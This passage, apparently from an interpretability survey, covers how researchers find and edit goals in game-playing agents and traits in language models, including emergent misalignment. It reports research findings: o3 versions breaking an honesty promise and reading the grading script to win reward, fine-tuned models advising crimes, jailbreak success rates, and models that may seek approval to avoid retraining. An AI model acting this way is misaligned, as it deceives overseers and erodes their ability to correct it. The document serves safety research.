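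To check that they could distinguish this failure from incompetence, they applied Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents and devices to paths in a small grid world. The comparison gave a 99.99% probability that a competent path to the goal's old position came from a goal-directed agent, the same as for a path to the goal's real position. The probability was 6.7% for a policy that had memorised one route and got lost when it started elsewhere.

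More varied training helps, though how much variety an agent needs depends on the game. In CoinRun, a game of running and jumping, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the training levels, and the agent learnt to run right and ignore coins elsewhere. Placing the coin at random in only 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found that spreading the coins over the last 20% of the level was enough for an agent to collect coins anywhere. The maze agent needed more variety. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random in increasingly large regions around the corner, and the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

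The CoinRun agent also shows that an agent may have no single goal. Its training method produces two outputs, one that chooses moves and one that predicts future reward. The predictions were highest beside the wall at the end of the level, with or without a coin in view. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran straight through it in all 114 trials, although it would have stopped there if its moves had served the goal implied by its predictions.

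### Retargeting the search

If an agent holds its goal in one place, an overseer might be able to write a different goal there. John Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, proposes doing this to advanced AI systems and calls it "retargeting the search". He assumes that training produces a general-purpose search process that would work for many different targets, and that the system has an internal concept of whatever its overseers want it to pursue, such as what the user intends. The overseers would find the search process and the concept, then set the search to aim at the concept.

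Retargeting a system's search would remove the risk that the system learns a different goal from the one its designers chose, but the designers would still have to choose well. Wentworth doubts that the method is robust enough for a superintelligence, since a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. He also suggests that a system without a retargetable search might not be very dangerous.

Commenters under the essay doubted that trained systems would contain such a search. One argued that if a system considers ten plans and picks the best, most of the work is in coming up with the ten, and if only the way it picks were changed, the system would still come up with plans for the old goal. Another gave the example of the chess program Stockfish, whose search could be set to keep as many pawns as possible instead of winning. The specialised rules for judging positions and the table of solved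 endgames that make the program fast would be of little use for that new goal.

Wentworth replied that some heuristics work for any goal. In a maze, for example, the straight-line distance to any destination is a useful first estimate of the walking distance. The disagreement is therefore about how much of a trained system's competence is tied to one goal, which researchers can examine in small agents.

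### The maze agent: a goal as a place

Mini and colleagues studied one of the maze networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained. During this network's training, the cheese was always somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right of the maze. The network has 3.5 million weights and 15 convolutional layers. It has no memory, so it chooses each move using only the current picture of the whole maze.

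In new mazes, this mouse sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes towards the corner. In about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the two fork, it reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. Mini and colleagues could predict its choice with 82.4% accuracy from three distances: cheese to corner, fork to cheese in steps, and fork to cheese in a straight line. An efficient agent would have no use for the straight-line distance, because its travel time depends only on the number of steps. They concluded that the network has several goals, which different situations activate, as shard theory predicts.

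One of the team also pointed out, in a comment on the first write-up, that the goal "go to the top right region" would not have earned full reward in training, because the mouse still had to find the cheese once it got there. So training had not simply picked one of two equally good goals.

To find the cheese-seeking part, the researchers looked about halfway through the network, where the activations form 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid laid out like the maze. They inspected the channels and found 11 whose high values moved when they moved the cheese. They then replaced the activations in those channels with ones from a different maze. This changed the most likely move at the fork in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore carry mostly the position of the cheese.

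Mini and colleagues next set a single activation in channel 55, one of these channels, to +5.5 and left the other 32,767 activations at that stage unchanged. The mouse often went to the matching spot in the maze and ignored the real cheese.

They measured this effect for every square in a set of mazes from which they had removed the cheese. For each square, they calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct moves along the shortest path there. In mazes 13 squares wide, the average was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. These are probabilities per move, not success rates for whole paths. A mouse with a 0.647 chance of making the right move at each step would complete a ten-step path without a mistake only about 1% of the time. The results also varied widely between squares, some of which the mouse reached easily.

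The edit works best for squares near the mouse's usual path to the top right corner and becomes less reliable further away. For the largest mazes, one researcher guessed, without measuring, that edits to the 11 channels would get the mouse to the top left corner about half the time and to the bottom right about 14% of the time. Placing real cheese on a square attracted the mouse more strongly than any edit did, so the network must also carry information about the cheese outside these channels.

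### Whether the edit changed a goal or a belief

A reader of the first write-up asked why channel 55 should count as part of the mouse's motivation, when it might only encode a belief about where the cheese is. One of the researchers replied that by "cheese-seeking motivation" he meant whatever part of the computation draws the mouse towards a target, which includes channel 55. The reader answered that editing beliefs would be a poor way to control a more capable agent, because no one could reliably predict what it would do with the new beliefs.

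Another experiment by Mini and colleagues supports the reader's interpretation. They recorded the network's activations in the same maze with and without cheese, then subtracted the difference from its activations as the mouse moved. The mouse then mostly ignored the cheese, and in many mazes it behaved exactly as if the cheese had been hidden. Adding the difference did not make the mouse more likely to seek the cheese. It should have done so if the difference represented how strongly the cheese attracted the mouse, but not if it represented only that there was cheese at a certain spot, because the network already had that information.

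The activation in channel 55 still counts as a goal under the definition used here, at least for nearby squares, because changing it sends the mouse somewhere else and leaves its ability to get through mazes intact. But the activation sets only a destination. The broader tendency to go wherever the cheese is must lie in both the weights that compute channel 55 from the picture and those that turn it into moves. To make the mouse seek gems instead of cheese, an overseer would have to change those weights or keep resetting the activation to match the gem's location.

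### The Heist agent: a goal as a level of activation

A master's student at the University of Cape Town studied an agent that seeks four kinds of object, whereas the maze agent sought only one. In the game, called Heist, the agent has to collect a blue, a green and a red key, always in that order, and use them to open locks on the way to a gem. The student trained a network with five convolutional layers for about 800 million steps.

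To look for channels like number 55, the student placed each of the four objects at the end of the same corridor and compared the activations as the agent approached. The network's first layer had channels that each detected one kind of object, including five for the blue key, five for the red key and three for the gem. In later layers, however, the same channels responded to all four objects, and their average activations rose and fell almost in parallel, with correlations of 0.956 and 0.931 in two of those layers. The level of activation differed between objects, so a channel might be higher throughout for the green key than for the blue one. Sparse autoencoders, which might have separated the objects into different features, reproduced the same pattern.

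If the level marks the target, adding the same number to every activation in a layer should change what the agent seeks. The student tested this in a cross-shaped maze with one object in each arm and no locks. Without any change to its activations, the agent went to the blue key 93% of the time, although it could have walked straight to the gem. Adding 4.8 to every activation in a late convolutional layer made it go to the green key 94% of the time. Subtracting 5.8 made it go to the red key 52% of the time.

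Other layers responded differently. In an earlier layer, adding just 0.3 sent the agent to the red key 75% of the time. The gem was hard to select except in the first layer, where the best offset worked in 50% of trials. The student could not predict which offset would select which object and had to try a range of them.

The way the activations change over a game suggests why the offsets work. They are strongly negative in parts of the maze the agent hasn't visited, and they move towards zero as it collects each object. In one channel, the average activation rose from −12.6 at the start of a game to −0.8 near the end. Adding a positive number to the whole layer makes the activations resemble those from later in the game, when the blue key is gone and the green one is next. This does not explain why subtracting a number leads the agent to the red key.

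The student then set the activations to zero over three of the four arms. The agent went into the remaining arm in every trial, although nothing blocked the other three. It did so even when the student shuffled the objects, so the negative values mark places worth visiting, whatever is there. Zeroing 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough for the full effect. Zeroing is better evidence of how the network normally works than the offsets are, because these activations are often zero in ordinary play, while the offsets push the network into states it may never otherwise reach.

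The level of activation may be more like a record of progress than a goal. The order of the keys is the same in every game, so the network can store it in its weights and use its activations to track how far the agent has got. On this view, adding 4.8 marks the first key as collected, so the agent moves on to the second, but the stored order doesn't change.

The agent's behaviour in the cross-shaped maze is also a case of goal misgeneralisation, because keys are useless without locks. Langosco and colleagues had found similar behaviour in a version of Heist that rewarded an agent for opening chests. They trained it in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where collecting every key was a good strategy. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it still took detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest.

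### The Craftax agent: goals in the weights

*Searching for Goals* describes an attempt to retarget an agent in Craftax, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. The agent must survive, fight monsters, gather materials and make tools, and it earns rewards for a long list of achievements. The researchers chose the game because they thought it might encourage long-term reasoning that the agent could direct at different goals. The agent is a transformer with about five million weights. It reads a store of recent observations, and the researchers trained it for a billion steps.

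They first looked for goals in the activations. Linear probes predicted with high accuracy what the agent would pursue, but probes on the raw observation did just as well. The agent's view and inventory usually make the next sensible action obvious, so a probe can predict it without reading a stored goal. Using the probes' directions as steering vectors did not make the agent pursue other goals.

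They then turned to the weights, with a variant of the grafting that Panigrahi and colleagues had used on language models:

1. They fine-tuned a copy of the agent for 50 million more steps with a different reward, for example only for killing cows, and heavily penalised changes to the weights.
2. They copied the weights that had changed most into the original agent.
3. They measured how much of the new reward the original agent now earned over 1,000 episodes.

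Copying 500 to 50,000 weights (0.01% to 1% of the total) from the fine-tuned agent into the original was enough for the original to do equally well. Different sets of copied weights made it kill cows, craft torches or build bridges across water.

Panigrahi and colleagues had found that copying the weights that moved furthest worked badly, but here it worked well. The difference is probably due to the penalty on the absolute size of each change, which pushes most changes to zero, so whatever the agent still learns has to fit into a few weights. The small size of the grafts may therefore reflect the fine-tuning more than where the original agent kept its goals. As Adewuyi and colleagues showed with language models, training can often put a new behaviour into an arbitrary small set of weights.

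### Did the grafts change a goal or strengthen a habit?

The researchers call their results inconclusive. The grafted weights might evaluate how attractive each action is for a certain goal, in which case strengthening them would give that goal more influence. Or they might hold immediate responses, such as mining coal when coal is nearby, and the graft might only strengthen those responses. The researchers lean towards the second explanation. They describe what they found as "goal-conditioned reflexes", with no sign of long-term reasoning that the researchers could redirect towards a different goal.

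The scores don't show whether the agent is pursuing a goal or following habits. An agent will earn more from cows than the original did whether it sets out to find them or just attacks every one it happens to meet. Even crafting torches, which requires gathering materials first, could result from a chain of habits if each step leaves the agent in a situation that triggers the next. The original agent had already learnt such steps, because most of the tasks the researchers chose are useful in the ordinary game.

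Further tests would separate the two explanations. One test is to start the cow-hunting agent in an area without cows. If it explored until it found some, and explored more than the original agent, the graft would have affected more than its response to a cow in view. Another is to block the usual way of getting coal but leave an unfamiliar one open. An agent with only a strengthened habit should fail, while an agent with a goal should at least sometimes find the other way. If one graft made the agent better at several routes to the same outcome, that would be good evidence of a goal.

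The existing evidence fits habits better, partly because the grafts are so specific. The researchers found no common set of goal weights that they could redirect to any target. Each new goal needed its own reward and its own round of fine-tuning, and the goals they tried were mostly things the agent already did. The grafts do pass the test for changing a goal, but a set of reflexes could also pass it, as long as the agent stays in situations that trigger them.

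### Why the three agents differ

| | Maze | Heist | Craftax |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Network** | Convolutional, 15 layers | Convolutional, 5 layers | Transformer |
| **What seems to set the target** | High values at one place in some channels | The overall level of shared channels, and which regions are negative | Weights that favour certain actions in certain situations |
| **Edit that redirected the agent** | One activation set to +5.5 | The same number added throughout a layer, or regions set to zero | 500 to 50,000 weights copied from a fine-tuned agent |
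| **What limits the edit** | Squares far from the route to the corner | No way to predict which number selects which object | Fine-tuning for every new goal |

The number of targets could explain the difference between the first two agents. A network that seeks one kind of object can dedicate channels to it, while a network that seeks four objects in turn can save space by using the same channels for each. But the networks also differ in size, and one example of each is too few to show which difference matters.

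How a network stores a destination, and how easily researchers can find it, also depends on the network's architecture. A convolutional network's activations are arranged like a map, so it is natural for the network to mark a destination by its position and easy for a researcher to notice the mark. The Craftax agent's transformer has no built-in map, so if it did store a destination, researchers could not find it by looking for a spot of high activation that moves with the coal.

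A third explanation concerns training. *EVOKE* (2026), which proposes a way to train agents, argues that an agent that meets each situation with only one goal can do well by associating familiar situations with habitual actions. Suppose a cow is on the agent's left and coal is on its right. If training always rewards coal in that situation, the agent only has to learn to go right. But if the goal is sometimes coal and sometimes beef, no fixed response works for both, so the network has to take the goal into account. It then also helps to keep knowledge about what each action does, which is the same for every goal, separate from judgements about which results are useful.

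None of the three agents had training of this kind. In Craftax, the list of rewarded achievements never changed and the observation usually showed what to do next, so representing the goal separately would have helped the network little. Heist always has the same order of keys. The maze agent did have to deal with cheese in different places, and its channels hold the cheese's position. *EVOKE*'s argument therefore fits all three results, although it was not made to explain them. Researchers could test it by training a Craftax agent that receives different instructions in otherwise identical situations, then checking whether probes on its activations predict its target better than probes on the game observation without the instruction.

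Differences in method may also explain some of the contrast. The failure to steer the Craftax agent is weak evidence that its activations hold no goal, since Jacopin's six failed attempts to change a rhyme turned out to be due to his methods. Fine-tuning can redirect almost any network, so the success of grafting in Craftax does not show that this agent stores goals in its weights in a way that the maze agent does not. A fair comparison would require using all the methods on each agent.

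Even so, the three experiments give little support to Wentworth's first assumption, since nobody found a general-purpose search in these agents that would accept any target. The Sokoban network comes closer because it compares routes, but *Searching for Goals* notes that Sokoban offers no other goal to give it. Small agents trained on a single game may not need a search that works with many targets. The researchers who studied Craftax suggest that agents built on language models could be easier to retarget, because a model trained on vast amounts of text may already have learnt goals about almost anything an overseer would want.

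## Goals and character traits in language models

A language model's breadth may make it easier to retarget, but it also makes the goals the model already has harder to find. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a scene in which a smuggler plots to steal a ship. While writing, the model has to represent both the smuggler's goal of stealing the ship and the user's goal of getting a good scene. It may also have an aim instilled by training, such as pleasing whoever rates the scene. A probe that detects "steal the ship" in the activations has found the smuggler's goal, which the model won't act on when it helps the next user with a tax form.

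### Whose goal is it?

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose a way to separate the goals of the character a language model plays from any goals of the network itself. They argue that a model learns in pretraining to simulate many characters, or *personas*, because predicting what people write requires modelling what they believe and want. *Post-training*, the later training that turns the model into a product, then refines one character, the Assistant, whose lines the model writes in conversations with users. On this view, it makes sense to ask what the Assistant wants, just as one can ask what a character in a novel wants, without settling whether the network has goals of its own.

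Marks and colleagues leave open whether the network has purposes of its own, apart from the Assistant's. The possibilities range from a network that is like an actor, playing the Assistant only to further its own hidden purposes, to one that is like an operating system, which runs the Assistant and has no purposes at all.

Marks and colleagues also give an example of how easily a goal can appear in a model's text without being a lasting one. When someone began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with the words "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of", the model continued with "making paperclips". An AI that fills the world with paperclips is a common example in writing about dangerous AI, and Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's post-training encouraged this goal. The opening words already included the claim that there was a secret goal,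 so the model only had to supply a likely one.

### Goals that come with the prompt

In the grid experiment with gpt-oss-20b, the goal clearly came from the prompt. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* reports that when the researchers swapped the goal square with the agent's starting square, the agent headed for the new goal, with no statistically significant change in performance. The goal square named in the text is therefore a goal by the definition used here. The agent could also form subgoals. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key first in every run.

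However, the prompt contained no instruction to pursue useless keys. In the version without a door, 75% of the agent's wrong moves still took it towards the key. That tendency must have come from the weights, whether as a goal or as a habit.

To find a lasting disposition, researchers have to vary the prompt and see what stays the same, or compare a model before and after training.

### Persona vectors

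In 2025, Chen and others introduced *persona vectors*, which are directions in the residual stream that correspond to character traits. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the method, which needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language. An automatic procedure collects two groups of activations, one with the trait and one without, and subtracts their averages:

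persona vector = mean activation with the trait − mean activation without it

If the trait is flattery, the subtraction cancels whatever the flattering and plain answers have in common, such as their topics, and keeps everything that differs. If the flattering answers also contain more exclamation marks, the vector will partly represent exclamation marks.

A developer can monitor a trait by measuring how far the activations lie along its vector, or suppress the trait by subtracting a multiple of the vector while the model runs. Both are useful after fine-tuning, which can unexpectedly push a model along such directions. By monitoring the flattery vector, developers would detect a shift toward flattery before a user complained. Subtracting the vector would counteract the shift but would not undo the changes to the weights, so the flattery could return when the subtraction stopped.

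### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) applied a similar method to whole characters. They had three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) play 275 roles, including editors, jesters and ghosts. In each role, each model gave 1,200 answers to the same 240 questions, and the researchers averaged the model's activations to get vectors for the roles.

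They then looked for the directions along which the role vectors differed most. In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical or theatrical characters to roles such as evaluator and analyst. The model's ordinary answers as the Assistant lay almost at the evaluator and analyst end, but well away from both ends of the next nine directions. Lu and colleagues therefore defined an *Assistant Axis* as the average activation for ordinary answers minus the average for the roles.

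Steering a model away from the Assistant made it more likely to lose its usual identity. When Qwen was playing a debugger and was asked its name, it normally said it was Qwen, a language model. Under steering it said it was "Alex Carter", a software developer with over a decade of experience. Stronger steering often produced mystical or theatrical prose. Steering towards the Assistant helped against *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Without steering, prompts that told the models to play harmful characters worked 65% to 89% of the time. Steering made harmful answers much rarer, mostly because the models gave harmless answers rather than refusing.

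Much of this axis seems to exist before post-training. Lu and colleagues extracted the axis from the post-trained versions of a Gemma and a Llama model and used it to steer the versions that had only been pretrained. When completing the phrase "My job is to", the steered models more often described supportive professional roles, such as therapist or consultant, and less often a religious purpose. Post-training may have built the Assistant largely from helpful human characters that the model learned in pretraining.

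The weights produce the axis in every conversation, but a model's position on it is temporary and depends heavily on what is said. Models stayed near the Assistant end when helping with code or editing, but drifted away when a simulated user described emotional troubles or pressed them about their own nature. The latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the next answer's position, but only about 10% of the change from the previous answer, so the position seems to follow the current message more than it builds up over time.

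To keep models near the Assistant, Lu and colleagues used *activation capping*, which acts only when the activations fall below a threshold τ:

h ← h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here h is an activation vector and v is the axis, scaled to length one. If τ is 5 and h's component along the axis is 3, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2v and raises the component to 5. If the component is already 6, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. Capping activations in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers, or 16 of Llama's 80, reduced harmful answers to the jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability. The researchers chose these settings by comparing many on the same kinds of test, so the figures may somewhat overstate how well capping works.

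Roles further from the Assistant on the axis led to more harmful answers on average, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52, but "demon" led to more harm than "angel" even though the two were about equally far away. A developer could therefore tell from a model's position on the axis that it had left its usual role, but not which role it had taken up or what that character wants.

### Emergent misalignment

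The best-studied change in a model's character comes from training on a narrow set of bad examples. In 2025, Betley and others fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called *emergent misalignment*. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course. The model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions they had selected, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

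In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found the same effect after fine-tuning models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. One model, fine-tuned on wrong advice about cars, told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank. Reinforcement learning also produced the effect in OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, which became broadly misaligned when a grader rewarded it for wrong answers, although a reward carries far less information than a written example. Wang and colleagues suggest that broad misalignment is "easy to specify" because the model may already have a representation of it.

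To find features that make GPT-4o misaligned after fine-tuning on bad examples, researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on activations from the model's middle layer. They selected the 1,000 features whose activity rose most after the fine-tuning, then steered the model with each one. The feature with the strongest effect, which they named "toxic persona", responds most to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction to the activations made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models less misaligned.

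The feature also served as an early warning of misalignment. When 5% of the training examples were bad, it became more active even though the model still scored 0% for misalignment. Misaligned answers appeared only when somewhere between 25% and 75% of the examples were bad. The feature was also more active in a version of GPT-4o trained to cheat on coding tests, which also scored 0% on the main misalignment test but was more deceptive in other tests.

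Reversing the change took little training. After 35 steps of fine-tuning on secure code, the misaligned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only 0.1% of the time. Fine-tuning on correct health advice reduced the rate to 0.5%, but the model was still more likely to write insecure code. The health advice seems to have stopped the bad behaviour from spreading without undoing what the model had learnt about code.

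### One direction and very small adapters

Wang and colleagues summarise two 2025 studies that found simpler ways to produce emergent misalignment. Turner and others produced it in models with as few as 0.5 billion weights, and with a rank-1 LoRA correction to a single weight matrix. A model with 14 billion weights could give misaligned answers 40% of the time while 99% of its answers remained coherent. Soligo and others took a misaligned model's average activation during misaligned answers and subtracted its average during aligned ones. Adding the resulting vector made an ordinary model misaligned, and ablating it made many different misaligned models better behaved.

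The arithmetic of a rank-1 correction helps explain why the two results fit together. The corrected matrix outputs

W₀x + b(a·x)

where a and b are learnt vectors. The correction always adds the same direction, b, and the input only determines how much of it to add. A rank-1 adapter is therefore a steering vector with a learnt volume control. It is far too small to contain everything a villain might say about politics, medicine and marriage, so that knowledge must already be in the original weights. Soligo and others also found that, in a model with several rank-1 adapters, different adapters could specialise in different kinds of misalignment.

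Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the origin of emergent misalignment. In four open models, fine-tuning on bad examples strengthened features for deception, manipulation and sarcasm and weakened features for safety and for the Assistant's identity. Steering with a single feature made ordinary models misaligned up to 62% of the time. Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents for text that activated the influential features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

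Bad training may instead damage the model's ability to keep its characters distinct. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes testing this by training a model on harmful examples while also training it to answer questionnaires in other characters exactly as it did before. If the Assistant still became harmful, a change of character would be enough to explain the harmful behavior, and the damage would be a side effect.

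### Holding the direction out of training

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) tested whether the relevant directions exist before any bad fine-tuning, using one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Nadaf ran the same answer through the model twice, once after a system prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as careful. Because the words of the answer were identical, any difference in their activations came from the description of the speaker.

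Nadaf extracted four directions in this way for each of four subjects, including code and sport. The sets for different subjects overlapped by 0.51 on a scale where random sets overlap by 0.0008 and identical ones by 1. Nadaf then intervened on these directions and measured how often the model gave misaligned answers:

| Intervention | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on bad advice | 27.7% |
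| The same, with the directions removed from the activations throughout | 0.0% |
| The same, with random directions removed instead | 27.5% |
| No fine-tuning, directions added to the activations | up to 45.4% |

The model in the second row showed no broader misalignment, but it also failed to learn the bad advice that the fine-tuning was meant to teach. Its score for giving such advice fell from 0.90 to 0. Removing the directions may have prevented it from learning to give bad advice on any subject, which would explain why no broader misalignment appeared. Removing them only after fine-tuning eliminated about 36% of the misalignment. The rest may depend on other directions, or removing the directions later may be less effective.

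Nadaf's directions also overlap considerably with the Assistant Axis, so removing them could have eliminated misalignment by changing the Assistant in general. But misalignment was still 0% when Nadaf removed only the part of the directions that doesn't overlap with the axis.

Nadaf cites a study by Drake and Eberstadt in which steering a seven-billion-weight model away from a persona direction during fine-tuning raised misalignment from 24% to 51%. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that training compensates for subtracting the direction but has nothing to compensate for when the direction is removed. They ran each condition only once, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

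### Changing a trait in the weights

Developers might prefer to correct the weights, because a steered model is safe only while the software running it applies the steering. Correcting the weights can work for a trait. For example, Ilharco and colleagues made GPT-2 Large less toxic by subtracting a weight difference.

Nadaf tried a narrower edit, removing only the component of a misaligned model's weight change that wrote along the persona directions. This component was 0.3% of the change, and removing it did not reduce misalignment. In another edit, Nadaf cleared the directions from the matrices that write to the residual stream, then added them back to the activations in increasing doses. Misalignment returned at the same dose as in the unedited model. When Nadaf extracted the persona directions again from the edited model, about 97% of the result lay in the space the edit was meant to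 clear.

Ilharco and colleagues subtracted everything that fine-tuning changed, including changes to when the model writes toxic text. Nadaf removed only the part that wrote along directions found in the activations. Bad fine-tuning may barely alter that part, since the original weights can already produce those directions and training only has to change what triggers them. This would also explain why blocking weight updates along the directions during fine-tuning barely changed misalignment, which was 26.6% with the block and 26.7% without it. Nadaf notes that all these edits used one simple method of translating activation directions into weights, and that a better method might work.

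Steering also overlaps with weight editing. A developer could steer a model permanently by building a steering vector into a layer as a bias, like the task vector for opposites. A full weight difference can do more, because its effect can depend on the input. For example, it can make a model flatter novelists but not engineers, which a fixed vector cannot do by itself. Neither method is better merely because it acts on activations or on weights, so a fair comparison has to look at particular changes.

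### Aiming for the grader's approval

Traits such as recklessness describe how a model behaves, while *reward-seeking* is closer to a goal. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the extent to which a model represents its *grader*, the process that scores its outputs, and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. A model that writes good code to get a high score will usually write the same code as one that does so because users want it.

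To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as style guides and meeting transcripts, in which the grader preferred one way of writing code and users preferred another. A second copy read documents with the preferences reversed. The measure of reward-seeking is then

gap = rate of a behaviour when the grader prefers it and users do not − rate when users prefer it and the grader does not

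Using two parties with opposite preferences was necessary. In early trials with one party at a time, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style, inferred that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. In a basic check on short programming tasks, the two-party version correctly identified whom each of three specially trained models had learnt to please.

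Højmark and colleagues applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning for ability, without safety training. In one task, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest and could finish only by breaking that promise. A late version broke it 87% of the time if it had read that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% if it had read that the grader rewarded honesty, a gap of 78 points. An early version did so 40% and 24% of the time, a gap of 16 points. The late version's honesty depended much more on what it had read about the grader. In a separate test, gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preferences by 33 points on average, and a version trained to cheat for rewards shifted by 86.

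Changing a model's beliefs about reward can redirect it without revealing whether it pursues reward for its own sake or to protect something else, as with the deceptive agent that aimed for corner B. Højmark and colleagues accept this limit, and their measure counts both models that pursue approval for its own sake and models that pursue it to avoid being retrained.

The method shows that the disposition exists but does not locate it in the network. It is partly visible in the models' written reasoning, where the o3 versions discussed graders in about 30% of transcripts on the tests designed for this. Højmark and colleagues also cite findings from the internals of two Anthropic models. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor that reads activations found signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes where neither the prompt nor the written reasoning mentioned one. In Claude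 Fable 5, linear probes could distinguish training tasks that were easier to cheat on from those that were harder, and the difference grew during training. Steering against the representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward.

That last result is the closest anyone has come to locating a reward-seeking goal in a language model, but the representation may encode only a belief about the grader rather than a goal. The same uncertainty applies to channel 55 in the maze network. A lower reward after steering is also ambiguous, because the model could have cheated less or just performed worse.

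Searching for features that become more active as reward rises does not isolate goals either. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) ran this search on a model during training on mathematics, and most of the features it found marked paragraph breaks, headings and the boundaries between steps of reasoning. The training runs were short, and representing the grader might be more useful to a model in a longer run on varied tasks.

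### Are these directions goals?

Someone could argue that persona directions hold goals as follows:

1. Information is a goal if changing it redirects behaviour to a different outcome and leaves competence intact.
2. Moving a model along a persona direction turns it from helping people to harming them, in many unrelated subjects.
3. The model remains coherent when this happens.
4. Harmful fine-tuning moves models along the same directions, and removing the directions makes those models less harmful, so researchers have not merely forced an artificial state on them.

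The fourth premise has the best evidence, since several teams found it with different methods and models, although in Nadaf's model the directions accounted for only about a third of the misalignment once it had formed. The second premise is weaker than it sounds, because these experiments mostly scored answers to questions, and a model can tell someone to rob a bank without pursuing a goal. The first premise also requires more competence than coherent answers show. The mouse in the maze had to reach its new destination, while a steered chatbot only had to write readable sentences. Wang and colleagues describe the answers produced with the toxic persona feature as sounding like a comically evil character, which is unlikely to persuade anyone to take harmful advice.

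The rival view is that the directions represent styles or roles, which only make some goals more likely. Wang and colleagues found ten features, several of which respond to sarcasm, and a person can sarcastically recommend a crime without wanting to cause one. The features also produced different faults, with the toxic persona feature leading to more illegal advice but not more factual errors, and a satire feature leading to factual errors. Nadaf's directions came from contrasting reckless speakers with careful ones, and a reckless person may not want anyone to get hurt. However, these directions represent more than writing style, because about 82% of the space they share across subjects lies outside the corresponding space for style.

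The role view fits this evidence better, but a model that takes on a role can also take on its goals. A persona direction may select a character, much as a task vector selects a procedure, with the model inferring the character's goals from what it has learned about such characters. The direction would then control which goals the model pursued without containing them. Someone who read "villain" from the activations would still not know whether this villain wanted money or revenge, which might depend on the prompt.

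Researchers could test whether steering changes a model's goals or only its manner or habits by giving a steered model tools and a task that takes many steps. If the model tried one harmful action, failed and gave up, the steering direction would have changed only its manner or habits. If it found another way to the same harmful result, something in the network would be setting a goal. Researchers could then look for what distinguishes a villain who wants money from one who wants revenge.

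Reward-seeking passes part of such a test, because changing the late o3 version's beliefs about the grader changed which outcome it worked towards. Some versions of o3 also sought the grader's approval another way, by searching for the grading script and reading it. This evidence doesn't show whether the goal belongs to the Assistant or to the network. The Assistant might have become a character who seeks the grader's approval, or the network might be playing an honest Assistant only while honesty earns a reward.

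## Reading out stored goals and plans in words

Researchers have to decide what to look for before they train a probe or build a persona vector. An overseer often cannot do that, because she doesn't know which goals a model might have. She needs a method that turns activations or weights into words, including words she had not thought of. Some of these methods list single words, some answer questions and some write whole descriptions. Because their output is easy to read, people can easily believe it when it is wrong.

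### How the Jacobian lens works

The simplest of these methods, the *logit lens*, treats an activation from a middle layer as if it came from the last layer:

softmax(W_U norm(h))

Here h is the activation, norm is the usual rescaling step, W_U is the unembedding matrix, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities, which rank every token in the vocabulary. The ranking is often sensible in late layers and gibberish in early ones, which represent information in a different format.

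The Jacobian lens corrects for the difference in format with one extra matrix per layer:

softmax(W_U norm(J h))

A *Jacobian* is a table of sensitivities. Each entry is the amount one number in the final residual stream changes per unit of change in one number in h, for small changes. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the Anthropic paper that introduced the lens, calculates these tables for an activation's effect on its own position and every later one, then averages them over 1,000 texts to get J.

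Averaging across texts separates a general tendency to say a word from an activation's effect in any one text. Suppose that nudging an activation in direction A raises the score for "spider" by 2, 3 and 1 in three texts, while direction B changes it by 6, −5 and −1. B has the larger effect in the first text, but its effects average to 0 while A's average to 2, so the lens links only A to "spider".

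Including later positions matters too. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), which collects comments Anthropic invited from outside experts, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gives the example of a model that has just read "Michael Jordan". The model has probably already looked up "basketball", although that is unlikely to be the next word. A method that considers only the next word would tend to miss it.

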